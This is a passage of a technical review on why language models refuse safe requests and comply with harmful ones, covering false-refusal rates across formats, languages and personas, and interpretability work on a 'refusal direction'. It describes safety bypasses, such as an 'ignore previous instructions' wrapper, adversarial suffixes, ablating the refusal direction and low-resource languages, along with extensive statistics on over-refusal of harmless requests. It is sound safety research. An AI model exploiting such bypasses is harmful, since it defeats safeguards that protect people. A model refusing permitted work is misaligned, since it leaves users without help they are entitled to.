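The format had a huge effect on harmless requests. GPT-4o refused 65 per cent of them in JSON and none in free text, and Llama 3.3 70B went from 92 per cent to none. Grok-4 refused only 4 per cent even in JSON. Offering refusal as one of three permitted decisions may have encouraged models to choose it. (The free-text test has only 120 harmless prompts, ten per language, but the gap is far too large for chance.)

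Pattnayak and Chowdhuri wrapped harmless text from Wikipedia in phrases typical of attacks, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, and counted a jailbreak whenever the model complied. GPT-4o complied 51 per cent of the time in JSON and over 99 per cent in free text. A review of the field, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), summarises the result as JSON inflating refusals without preventing jailbreaks. That is accurate only with this unusual meaning of "jailbreak", since no harmful request was involved.

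For harmful requests, the study measured leakage, meaning replies that contained a planted marker or words from a list of unsafe terms. GPT-4o leaked on 0.1 per cent of these requests in JSON and on none in free text. Its many extra refusals in JSON prevented almost no harm, because they fell on harmless requests and there was hardly any leakage to prevent. An operator who tracked only the total number of refusals might have thought the model was safer in JSON.

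In JSON, Sarvam 1, a model built for Indian languages, refused 92 per cent of harmless requests and failed to refuse 39 per cent of harmful ones, compared with 17 and 15 per cent in free text. Both error rates were higher in JSON, but this may reflect trouble with the format more than with deciding what to refuse, since only 19 per cent of the model's JSON replies on the wrapped tasks were valid. We can't calculate how JSON changed the other models' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because the study reports their failures to refuse harmful requests only for free text, where the rates ranged from 12 to 21 per cent.

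The same caution applies to the study's result on spelling. When the wrapped tasks were written in Latin letters instead of the language's own script, average compliance in JSON fell from 76 to 42 per cent. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri count this drop as fewer successful jailbreaks, but because the tasks were harmless, it could equally be a rise in false refusals or in malformed replies, which are scored as abstentions.

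### Personas and medical context

Phrasing can change refusals within English too. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models to label texts as a member of one of 15 groups would, with the groups defined by gender, race, religion or disability. When the models rated how offensive a text was, adding a persona raised Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate from almost zero to 13 per cent and Llama-3-8B's from 9 to 23 per cent. Across models and the two more sensitive tasks, refusals averaged 15 per cent for a Black persona and 4 per cent for an able-bodied one. The task was equally harmless for both personas, so the models seem to have reacted to the mention of race.

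The effect was not universal, as Llama-3.2-3B and both Qwen2.5 models almost never refused. The choice of model and task affected refusals more than the persona did. Models refused more often when they could answer at length than when they had to reply with only a label. In IndicJR the stricter format produced more refusals, but that format included an option to refuse. None of the tasks in the persona study was harmful, so it can't show whether personas also made models comply with more harmful requests. A lower threshold for refusing would explain the extra refusals just as well as a reduced ability to tell harmful requests from safe ones.

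Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) included risky requests in *Food Noise & False Safety*. They made 11,712 prompts by combining statements about the user with questions about food, and varied the risk of each part separately. The table shows how often three models refused outright.

| Statement and request | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral statement, ordinary request | 0% | 5.1% | 0% |
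| Neutral statement, risky request | 0% | 1.9% | 15.5% |
| Risky statement, ordinary request | 45.9% | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Risky statement, risky request | 69.5% | 82.9% | 96.6% |

When the user mentioned an eating disorder or the prompt gave another warning sign, Gemma refused almost every ordinary question, such as whether the user could eat butter. But it almost never refused a request for a risky diet, such as a day's meals within 1,000 calories, when the user had said only that they wanted to eat well. It seems to have relied on familiar warning signs in the statement accompanying the request and missed the danger in the request itself. Unfamiliar phrasing could produce both errors in this way.

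Gemma made both errors only if those refusals were wrong. A clinician specialising in eating disorders reviewed 268 replies and rated every full refusal as safe, so unsafe advice counts as an error in the study but refusal does not. Someone who thinks a person with anorexia should get an answer about butter would consider many of Gemma's refusals wrong. Mentioning the illness also changes what a good reply is, so, unlike translations, these prompts are not the same request in different words.

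## Which internal step fails: recognising harm or acting on it

A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to recognise the harm, or may have recognised it and answered anyway. Its replies alone don't show which happened. The remedies differ, because a model that doesn't recognise the harm has to learn to, whereas one that does may only need a change in how it uses that information.

### The refusal direction

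Most studies of this question build on a method from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. At each layer, a model's activations for one token are a list of several thousand numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The method finds a direction in that space:

1. Run the model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, and record the activations at a given layer and token.
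2. Average the activations over each set and subtract one average from the other: r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless).
3. Repeat this at other layers and tokens, and keep the r that does best in two tests on further prompts.

The first test removes the direction. If r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1, the researchers replace every activation x, at every layer and token, with

x' = x − (x·r̂) r̂

In two dimensions, with r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 5), the component of x along r̂ is 7. Subtracting 7r̂ from x leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r̂. The second test adds r to the activations at one layer.

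Without any intervention, the chat models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. They answered many of them once the direction was gone, so refusal depends on it. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions, so it is also enough to cause refusal. (The researchers induced those refusals on purpose, so they are not a measurement of how often the models make false refusals unaided.)

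Neither test shows what the direction represents. A well-trained model refuses almost all of the harmful instructions in step 1 and answers the harmless ones. The difference between the two averages therefore mixes whether the request is harmful with whether the model is about to refuse it.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated recognising harm from acting on it by reading the model's activations at two tokens. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens, called the chat template, after the user's request to mark the start of the model's turn. Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request, when the model has processed everything the user asked, and a refusal direction at the last token of the template, when it computes the first word of its reply. According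 to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, they also showed by intervention that the two mechanisms are separable, and that some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the harmfulness signal stays high.

If a model's harmfulness and refusal signals can occur separately, each error has at least two possible causes. The model may comply with a harmful request because the harmfulness signal is weak, or because a strong signal doesn't lead to refusal. It may refuse a safe request because it wrongly classifies the request as harmful, or because something other than apparent harm triggers refusal.

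### What a linear probe can show

To find out whether activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, researchers usually train a linear probe. This is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the activations by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activations, and researchers fit w and b on labelled examples. They often report the probe's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

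A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model's later layers may not use it. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell long requests from short ones, and it reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94 on activations from just before the reply. This result does not show that models use a request's length to decide whether to refuse it.

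The AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. If every score fell by the same amount, the AUROC would not change, but a model that refuses requests scoring above a fixed threshold would stop refusing many harmful ones.

### Fine-tuning that weakens refusal but leaves harm readable

Cao and colleagues provide the most thorough evidence that a model can still recognise harm when it fails to refuse. They studied fine-tuning on harmless data, such as general instructions or school mathematics, which often makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Like compression, this fine-tuning changes the weights after safety training.

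The study covers eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each on five harmless datasets, three times per dataset, mostly with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Another 18 runs updated all the weights of two models, bringing the total to 138 fine-tuned models. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

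Before any fine-tuning, the researchers fitted probes on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to 288 other requests of each kind in every fine-tuned model. Keeping the probes fixed tests whether the information that separates harmful from harmless requests is still in the same place and form. Refitting them for each model would show only that the information was still there somewhere. The main measure, retention, is the d' between a probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests in the fine-tuned model, divided by the d' in the original model.

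| Median retention | Request's last token, refusal weakened | Request's last token, refusal kept | Template's last token, refusal weakened | Template's last token, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 103% | 101% | 38% | 87% |
| Refitted probe | 103% | 102% | 67% | 95% |
| Frozen probe, XSTest prompts | 96% | 99% | 80% | 96% |
| Frozen probe, requests from other sources | 84% | 94% | 46% | 89% |
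| Frozen probe for request length | 99% | 99% | 58% | 72% |

The frozen probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at the end of the request in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7 per cent of the harmful ones. By the end of the template, the representations of harmful requests had moved closer to those of harmless ones. In the models with weakened refusal, the original threshold missed a median of 39 per cent of harmful requests at this later position, compared with at most 3 per cent at the end of the request.

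Models with lower retention at the template's last token also had larger rises in harmful compliance, with a Spearman rank correlation of −0.87 across all 138 models. Within a single model, the requests it complied with had drifted furthest. On a scale where the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones 1, the median at the end of the template was 0.39 for requests that models answered and 0.62 for those they still refused. At the end of the request, the answered ones were still at 0.95.

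The correlation is close to what we should expect, so it is weak evidence about causes. The model computes the first word of its reply at the template's last token, so a model that has begun to answer instead of refusing must have changed there or in a later layer. The length probe also lost much of its separation at this token, which suggests that fine-tuning disturbs the position in general. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. Their more informative result is that harm remained readable at the end of the request however much refusal weakened.

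The near-perfect separation comes partly from the harmful and harmless requests having different sources. In the original models, the same probes reached an AUROC of only 0.67 to 0.93 when separating unseen harmful requests from OR-Bench's hard safe prompts. With requests from other sources, retention of the separation at the end of the request fell to 84 per cent where refusal had weakened, so some recognition may have been lost. On XSTest, the drift at the end of the template almost disappeared in the four Qwen models, which kept 94 to 101 per cent of their separation there despite complying with more harmful requests.

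The researchers judged only the replies to harmful requests, so they did not measure false refusals. Harmless requests kept their original scores at the end of the template, and none crossed the threshold, so these scores give no sign that false refusals increased. But the harmless requests were ordinary instructions, which models rarely refuse.

In the original models, the probe at the end of the template flagged 47 to 83 per cent of OR-Bench's hard safe prompts as harmful, while the probe at the end of the request flagged only 1 to 6 per cent. This fits the idea that models can refuse safe requests without representing them internally as harmful. However, the end-of-request probe also flagged only 27 to 51 per cent of unseen harmful requests, compared with 97 to 99 per cent for the end-of-template probe, so part of the difference comes from its higher threshold.

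### Unfamiliar languages

Aziz and colleagues argue that models still represent harm in low-resource languages but fail to act on it. They measured refusals in 23 languages and computed a harmfulness direction from prompts in ten high-resource languages, at the layer where removing it reduced refusals most. Removing it cut refusals of harmful prompts in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen2.5-7B and below 15 per cent in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

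They then measured how far each prompt in the other languages pointed along this direction. Harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages, even where the models refused few of them. But they scored lower than harmful prompts in high-resource languages, so fewer reached the range in which the models normally refuse. Adding the direction restored many refusals, although low-resource languages needed a larger addition.

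An AUROC of 0.85 is well above chance, but it does not indicate good recognition. If the two groups of scores follow bell curves with equal spread, it corresponds to a d' of about 1.5. Even with the best possible threshold, a model using this score would refuse 23 per cent of harmless prompts and answer 23 per cent of harmful ones. In English, the refusals of these three models had a d' of about 4. So in a language with an AUROC near 0.85, a model that acted perfectly on the signal would still make far more of both errors than it does in English.

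Aziz and colleagues also tested a repair, which gives better evidence than a probe because it changes the model's behaviour. A small classifier reads each prompt's activations, and the software adds the direction if the classifier labels the prompt harmful or removes the direction if it labels the prompt harmless. After calibration with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language, the average refusal rate for harmful prompts in the six low-resource languages rose from 43.9 to 67.2 per cent. This study also measured the refusal rate for harmless prompts, which rose from 9.9 to 12.7 per cent.

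The failures that remained with the direction added had different causes in different models. The classifier had labelled 94 per cent of the harmful prompts that Gemma still didn't refuse as harmless, so recognition had failed. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled 68 per cent of such prompts as harmful, but the model still didn't refuse them. In Amharic, the most extreme case, the classifier labelled 84 per cent of harmful prompts correctly, but Qwen refused only 32 per cent. Llama's remaining failures were split about evenly between prompts the classifier had labelled harmful and those it had labelled harmless.

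Lower harmfulness scores explain why models refuse fewer harmful requests but not why they refuse more harmless ones, since a lower score doesn't make a model more likely to refuse. The repair's results in Yoruba hint at the cause of these false refusals. It lowered Gemma's rate from 30.4 to 25.6 per cent, but Qwen's rose from 39.8 to 48.6. Either the classifier mistook many harmless Yoruba prompts for harmful ones, or Qwen refused them for a reason unrelated to this direction, such as not understanding them.

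### Evidence that recognition itself weakens

Two other studies of low-resource languages found much weaker signals. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, tested Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English prompts and also rewrote them for local settings. The researchers computed the usual difference between harmful and harmless prompts in English (r_en) and in each African language (r_lang), then measured how much of the English difference the other language retained:

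retained share = (r_lang · r_en) ÷ (r_en · r_en)

A share of 100 per cent would mean that harmful and harmless prompts are as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. The main results are for layer 16 of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For the direct translations, the share was below 10 per cent in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27 per cent. In six of those 11 combinations the share was negative, meaning that harmful prompts pointed less towards the English direction than harmless ones did.

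A small retained share doesn't by itself contradict Aziz and colleagues, because a probe's AUROC measures how often a harmful prompt outscores a harmless one, not how far apart their average scores are. Suppose harmful prompts average 10 along the direction in English and 1 in Amharic, while harmless prompts average 0 in both, so the retained share is 10 per cent. If the Amharic scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, a harmful prompt outscores a harmless one 84 per cent of the time. A model that refuses only above 5 would answer all the harmful Amharic prompts, even though a threshold of 0.5 would catch most of them.

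The two studies' results do conflict, since the negative shares imply that the English direction ranks the prompts the wrong way round. But the studies used different prompts, and Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages and chose the best layer for each model. Their harmful prompts were blatant and their harmless ones were everyday instructions, which may be easier to tell apart in any language. I don't think either set of figures settles how well these models recognise harm in Amharic.

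The retained share does not predict behaviour very well either. In Aziz and colleagues' tests, Llama refused 39 per cent of harmful prompts in Swahili and 10 per cent in Amharic, which matches its much higher retained share in Swahili. But Qwen2.5 also refused more in Swahili (23 against 4 per cent), although its share was about −1 per cent in both languages.

Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. They also warn that the models split Amharic words into many fragments, which may distort the activations before any safety decision. Poor comprehension clearly does not explain every failure, because Mistral carried out at least one harmful request in fluent Swahili. The researchers estimated the probability that a model would begin with a standard refusal phrase, rather than judging its replies. That probability averaged about 1 per cent on harmful prompts. They did not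 measure false refusals.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested an earlier claim that a refusal direction from one language works in all others. That claim rested on 14 languages, of which only Yoruba was clearly low-resource. Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. The last column gives the silhouette score, which measures how much closer each prompt's activations are to its own group (harmful or harmless) than to the other. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the groups overlap.

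| Language | Harmful requests answered | With the English direction removed | With the English direction added | Separation of harmful and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 99.8% | – | 0.36 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 43% | 0.07 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 41% | 0.05 |

The model behaved much the same in Belarusian, a close relative of Russian, as in English. In Tajik and Bashkir, it seems to have failed both to recognise harm and to act on it. It barely separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, which suggests weak recognition. Even when Ivanova added the refusal direction, which bypassed recognition, the model answered more than 40 per cent of the harmful requests.

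Directions computed from the Tajik and Bashkir prompts themselves were almost useless. Removing a working refusal direction should make a model comply more, but removing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance with Bashkir requests from 88 to 72 per cent. We would expect this if the difference between the two averages was mostly unrelated to refusal.

The low silhouette scores don't rule out a readable harm signal, because the score depends on overall distance and can be low even if one direction separates the two groups well. Ivanova also found that the Bashkir direction resembled the English one most closely at layers 35 to 40, but the main measurements came from layer 30. A study that reads a single layer could therefore conclude that a signal is missing when it is at a different layer. This limitation also applies to Oppong and colleagues' figures for layer 16. Ivanova tested only one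 model, relied on machine translation, and reported no false refusals.

### A surviving direction in compressed models

The main evidence for compressed models comes from Chhabra and Khalili (2025), *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They compressed Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B by pruning half the weights or quantizing the models with LLM.int8() or AWQ. They then computed a new refusal direction in each compressed model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and repeated the two tests. Removing the direction still made the models comply with harmful instructions, and adding it still made them refuse harmless ones.

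Chhabra and Khalili also compared each new direction with the original by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity was at least 0.99 in all four quantized models but between 0.34 and 0.90 in the pruned ones. They conclude that pruning harms safety more than quantization does because it changes the direction more. The table shows their results for the pruned models on 100 harmful prompts. The last column gives the results when each prompt was followed by an adversarial suffix, which is text designed to defeat refusal.

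| Model | Cosine similarity to the original direction | Harmful prompts not refused | Not refused, with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, original | – | 16% | 9% |
| Wanda, safety text | 0.35 | 17% | 13% |
| Wanda, general text | 0.54 | 17% | 24% |
| Smallest weights removed | 0.34 | 60% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | – | 1% | 1% |
| Wanda, safety text | 0.73 | 1% | 4% |
| Wanda, general text | 0.90 | 4% | 13% |

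(The labels "safety text" and "general text" refer to the sample text that Wanda used to decide which weights mattered.)

These figures don't support the explanation very well. Two pruned versions of Llama-2 had almost the same similarity, 0.35 and 0.34, but one refused about as often as the original and the other failed to refuse 60 per cent of the prompts. In Llama-3, the version whose direction had turned less lost more refusals. The similarity may also be misleading, because the selection procedure usually picked a different layer or token in the pruned models, and directions from different places could differ even without pruning. The one pruned model whose direction came from the same place as the original's had the highest similarity, 0.90. The researchers also identified refusals by stock phrases, so some of the responses counted as non-refusals in the 60 per cent may have been nonsense.

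To repair the pruned models, Chhabra and Khalili changed the weights of one layer to slightly strengthen its output along the original refusal direction. This reduced the success of most attacks and left accuracy on general benchmarks about the same. But the change amplifies the layer's output along that direction for safe requests as well as harmful ones, and they did not measure false refusals before or after the repair. They used harmless prompts only to find the direction and to test whether adding it caused refusal.

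### Why a working direction is not enough

Adding or removing the refusal direction can show that a model acts on this signal, but not that it recognises harm, because the researchers set the signal themselves and bypass the step that normally sets it. Similarly, pressing the test button on a smoke alarm shows that the siren works, but not that the sensor detects smoke.

Suppose a model refuses when a prompt scores above 5 along the refusal direction. Harmful prompts average 8 and safe ones 2, with a standard deviation of 2, so the model refuses 93 per cent of harmful prompts and 7 per cent of safe ones. Degradation then moves the averages to 5.5 and 4.5. The model now refuses 60 per cent of harmful prompts and 40 per cent of safe ones, so both error rates have risen from 7 to 40 per cent.

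The degraded model would still pass both tests. Adding 6 to every score makes it refuse more than 99 per cent of all prompts, and setting every score to 0 makes it refuse none. The difference between the averages has shrunk from 6 to 1, but scaling the direction to a standard length hides this. To detect the damage, researchers would have to compare the scores of individual safe and harmful prompts before and after compression. They would also have to compare the refusals, because the average position along the direction tracked compliance only weakly in Kaya's quantized builds.

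### Refusal as a fallback

To comply, a model must also be able to write a harmful answer, and this ability appears to be separate from both recognising harm and refusing. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each weight contributes to harmful answers by multiplying the weight by the gradient of the model's error on those answers. They zeroed the weights that contributed most, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This removed only 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

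The pruned models produced far less harmful content, even under jailbreaks that disabled refusal. Under those jailbreaks, they often wrote incoherent text instead. They could still identify harmful requests and explain the danger. Removing the weights that supported refusal weakened refusal but left the ability to produce harmful content intact.

The pruned models also began to refuse safe requests. They declined to explain or detect harm until the researchers started the reply for them, and they refused more harmless questions about personal finance. Orgad and colleagues suggest that refusal is a natural fallback. If so, damage elsewhere in a model could cause false refusals even though the model still recognises harm. However, the pruning was deliberate and extremely selective, and it reduced harmful answers while increasing false refusals, so it did not produce both failures together.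 The researchers report the over-refusal as an observation, supported by the finance questions, and not as one of their main measurements.

### One direction or several

Researchers disagree about whether refusal depends on one direction. *Minionese* summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found cones in which every direction can control refusal. A cone contains every direction made by adding positive amounts of a few basic directions, so a model with a refusal cone has infinitely many refusal directions. Some of these may still act through the same mechanism, so we can't infer the number of mechanisms from the number of directions.

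*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety, for lack of ability, and because the request was unclear. The directions differed, though those for safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled the rest. Removing one direction left other components of refusal in place, but adding any of them produced the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing safe ones. The study attributes this to a core of features that all kinds of refusal share, plus others that mainly shape the refusal's wording.

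Both views can therefore be partly right. One direction may be enough to control how readily a model refuses, even if several components contribute to the decision. The shared trade-off, for which this study did measure false refusals, also suggests a limit to repairs that add a refusal direction to every prompt. They lower the threshold for refusing but do not make the model better at telling harmful requests from safe ones. Aziz and colleagues' repair could improve this because it first used a classifier to select which prompts should get the direction.

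### From concentrated to distributed refusal

Xu and colleagues propose that the two accounts describe opposite ends of a range, from models where a few directions carry refusal to models where many components share it. They base this on evidence that cache rounding makes models lose refusals in different ways, depending on their channel geometry. They argue that a model's place on the range depends on its safety training rather than its architecture. Their measures count only lost refusals, so they don't show whether models at one end are also more likely to refuse safe requests.

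Developers vary both training and architecture, so comparing finished models can't easily separate their effects. Nguyen and colleagues instead used three methods to train three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B) to refuse. The first trained models to imitate example replies, the second to imitate replies that first reason about safety, and the third, ORPO, to learn from pairs of better and worse replies. To find which parts of each model affect refusal, they used activation patching, which copies a component's activations from one prompt's run into another's and measures how the output changes.

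The training method affected how refusal worked in all three models. Training on reasoning produced a refusal direction unlike those from imitation or ORPO, which were more similar to each other. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked in the middle layers after imitation or ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after training on reasoning. Architecture also mattered. After imitation or ORPO, refusal in Gemma was spread evenly over many components, whereas refusal in the imitation-trained Llama depended heavily on a single attention head. These results support Xu and colleagues' claim about training but not their claim that architecture plays no part. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because ORPO needed paired replies and so used a different set of prompts.

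This study measured false refusals on XSTest's safe prompts. The two Gemma versions with evenly spread refusal refused 36.0 and 31.6 per cent of them, while the version trained on reasoning, whose refusal was less evenly spread, refused only 0.8 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the even spread contributes to false refusals. But refusal was similarly uneven in Llama's reasoning-trained version, which refused 42.8 per cent, so evenness alone doesn't predict false refusals. Nguyen and colleagues did not compress any of these models, so the study doesn't show whether spreading refusal evenly makes false refusals or compliance with harmful requests less likely to increase when a model degrades.

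## What joint failure does and does not show about representation

When a model degrades and makes more of both errors, it is tempting to conclude that it has lost the internal information it uses to recognise harm. Xu and colleagues argue partly along these lines about Yi-1.5-9B, which made far more of both errors with a 2-bit cache. They infer a loss of discrimination and attribute it to rounding errors in the few internal directions that carry the refusal signal. In full, the argument has four steps:

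1. Both error rates rose.
2. So the model became worse at separating harmful requests from safe ones.
3. So the degradation damaged the model's internal information about harm.
4. So the model decides whether to refuse by reading one score that all requests share.

Garbled replies and judging errors can make the rates of refusing safe requests and complying with harmful ones both appear to rise when the model's decisions haven't changed. Even if the rise is real, the conclusions about information and scores need separate evidence.

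### Two errors measured on different kinds of prompt

Every joint failure lowers d', so the model's refusals separate the two groups of test prompts less well. But within any one topic or style, the model may still separate harmful requests from safe ones as well as it did before degradation. It may apply a different threshold to each topic or style, and degradation may move those thresholds in opposite directions.

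Suppose safe requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 3.29, each with a standard deviation of 1, whether users write them plainly or in the style of a jailbreak. The refusal threshold starts at 1.64 for both styles. Degradation lowers it to 0.84 for plain requests and raises it to 2.45 for jailbreak-style ones.

| | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, either style | 95% | 5% | 3.3 |
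| After, plain requests | 99.3% | 20% | 3.3 |
| After, jailbreak-style requests | 80% | 0.7% | 3.3 |
| After, both styles pooled | 90% | 10% | 2.5 |
| After, harmful jailbreaks and plain safe requests | 80% | 20% | 1.7 |

A researcher who tests the model on harmful jailbreaks and plain safe requests will find that both error rates have risen from 5 to 20 per cent. If the researcher tests harmful and safe requests in both jailbreak and plain styles but pools the results, both rates still double. The researcher has to separate the results by style to see that the model distinguishes harmful from safe requests as well as before.

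Kaya's 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B is a mild real example. It refused 1.2 percentage points more of XSTest's plain safe prompts and complied slightly more often with held-out harmful jailbreaks. Together these changes look like a small joint failure, although neither is statistically significant. But the build had become more permissive with jailbreak-style requests in general, since it also refused fewer harmless ones. In Qwen2.5-3B, refusals fell by 6.4 points on XSTest's plain safe prompts but by only 1.0 on harmless jailbreak-style requests.

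The way researchers select prompts can also make one error easier to detect than the other. Zhang and colleagues kept a safe prompt in their *FalseReject* set only if at least one of a group of models refused it. Across a fixed set of models, the average refusal rate was 40 per cent on FalseReject, 12 per cent on XSTest and 6 per cent on OR-Bench. Many FalseReject prompts must be close to some model's refusal threshold. Blunt harmful requests are usually far from it, so a small disturbance could change many decisions on the safe prompts but few on the harmful ones.

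Some evidence suggests that a model can have separate thresholds. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) studied different kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, which declines harmful requests and questions about its own instructions in visibly different ways. Disabling the internal features aligned with one kind mainly reduced refusals of that kind. Training can also tie refusals to particular words. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) varied the stock refusal sentences in a model's training examples and found that false refusals depended on how repetitive the sentences were and on their association with keywords. Neither study shows that compression moves such thresholds in opposite directions.

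### Internal information and behaviour can change separately

A model may also keep its information about harm but use it badly. Cao and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model can still hold readable information about a request's harmfulness even when it complies with the request.

*Silent Alarm* made a similar comparison in quantized models. Its method takes each layer's activations just before the model replies, estimates which 100 tokens they most favour for later output, and counts how many of those tokens are on a fixed list of words about danger, illegality and refusal. The AUROC below measures how well this count separates harmful prompts from safe ones with alarming vocabulary.

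| 16-bit → 4-bit weights | AUROC for danger words | Harmful replies to harmful prompts | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.90 → 0.85 | 20.4% → 18.8% | 4.1% → 3.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.97 → 0.97 | 4.8% → 4.8% | 2.8% → 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 → 0.97 | 6.7% → 5.4% | 4.1% → 3.7% |

Qwen3-1.7B's internal separation of safe and harmful prompts weakened, yet it made slightly fewer errors of both kinds. In Qwen3-4B, the danger words separated the prompts as well as before, but words expressing willingness to help shifted towards the harmful prompts, without noticeably changing the model's replies. None of these models showed joint failure, and the measure depends on the chosen word list. Still, the results are a reason not to infer internal damage from behaviour, or the reverse.

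Xu and colleagues make this kind of inference. In their abstract, they describe safety features as 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding noise than the representation as a whole. In their derivation, the signal-to-noise ratio along the refusal directions is α times the overall ratio, where α is the average energy per dimension in those directions divided by the average over all dimensions. An α between 0.001 and 0.01 would explain why refusals fail while perplexity stays normal. But in the main text they introduce this low energy as a condition ("if"), so the loss of refusals can't also be evidence for it.

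### Relying on cruder cues

A simple model shows how both errors can rise with no noise and no loss of information. Suppose that a model refuses a request when

a × harm + b × alarming words > 2

Here harm is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a safe one, and alarming words is 1 if the request contains any and 0 if not. The weights a and b determine how much each cue matters.

| Request | a = 3, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 3 | a = 1, b = 1 |
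|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, no alarming words | 0: answers | 0: answers | 0: answers |
| Safe, alarming words | 1: answers | 3: refuses (error) | 1: answers |
| Harmful, no alarming words | 3: refuses | 1: answers (error) | 1: answers (error) |
| Harmful, alarming words | 4: refuses | 4: refuses | 2: answers (error) |

With a = 3 and b = 1, every decision is right. With a = 1 and b = 3, the model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process and complies with a harmful request that is innocently worded. Its information about harm is as accurate as before, but the decision now depends mainly on the request's wording.

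Weakening a alone cannot produce both errors, because the harm term is 0 for every safe request and changing a never affects those decisions. The last column therefore contains only false compliance. Strengthening b alone produces only false refusals. For both errors to occur, the threshold must be at least a but less than b. Degradation could cause both without strengthening either cue if it weakened the harm signal and lowered the threshold. For example, a = 0.5, b = 1 and a threshold of 0.75 give the same two errors as the middle column.

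### How much refusals depend on words

Models differ widely in how much they rely on alarming words, even before compression. In the small model SmolLM2, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) estimated a weight of 2.83 for harm and 0.55 for alarming words, close to the first column of the table. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model after standard safety training. The model resisted 98.7 per cent of 150 harmful jailbreaks but also refused 94.7 per cent of benign requests that kept the same sensitive words. A model that refused almost everything would give the same figures, so the test would be stronger if it included benign requests without those words.

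*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) reports the most direct measurements, made by changing single words in prompts for eight uncompressed models. Adding an unrelated alarming word to the end of harmful prompts that the models had sometimes answered raised refusals by 10 to 49 percentage points. The models may still have understood the request. Qwen3.5-4B refused more often when the extra word was present, even though it could usually identify the word as an accident when asked in a separate chat.

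They also took safe prompts that a model had refused and replaced one influential word with a harmless synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points, whereas replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2. The same replacement reduced refusals of harmful prompts by 8 to 23 points, although for a quarter of those prompts no harmless word could preserve the meaning. Alarming words therefore contribute to both correct and false refusals, as b does in the formula. Language models, not people, checked that the new wording kept the meaning, so some replacements may have made the request milder.

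The relevant cues may look harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* defines a trigger as the wording left in a harmful training example after the explicitly harmful words are removed. Someone who tested only violent or criminal terms could miss these cues.

Evidence that compression makes models use cruder cues comes from other tasks. In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) pruned BERT, an earlier language model, and tested whether it could tell if one sentence follows from another. Removing 60 per cent of the weights lowered accuracy from 84.2 to 83.4 per cent on ordinary examples, but from 59.8 to 52.8 per cent on examples designed to defeat shortcuts. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) likewise found that heavy pruning made image classifiers more sensitive to unusual or altered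 images.

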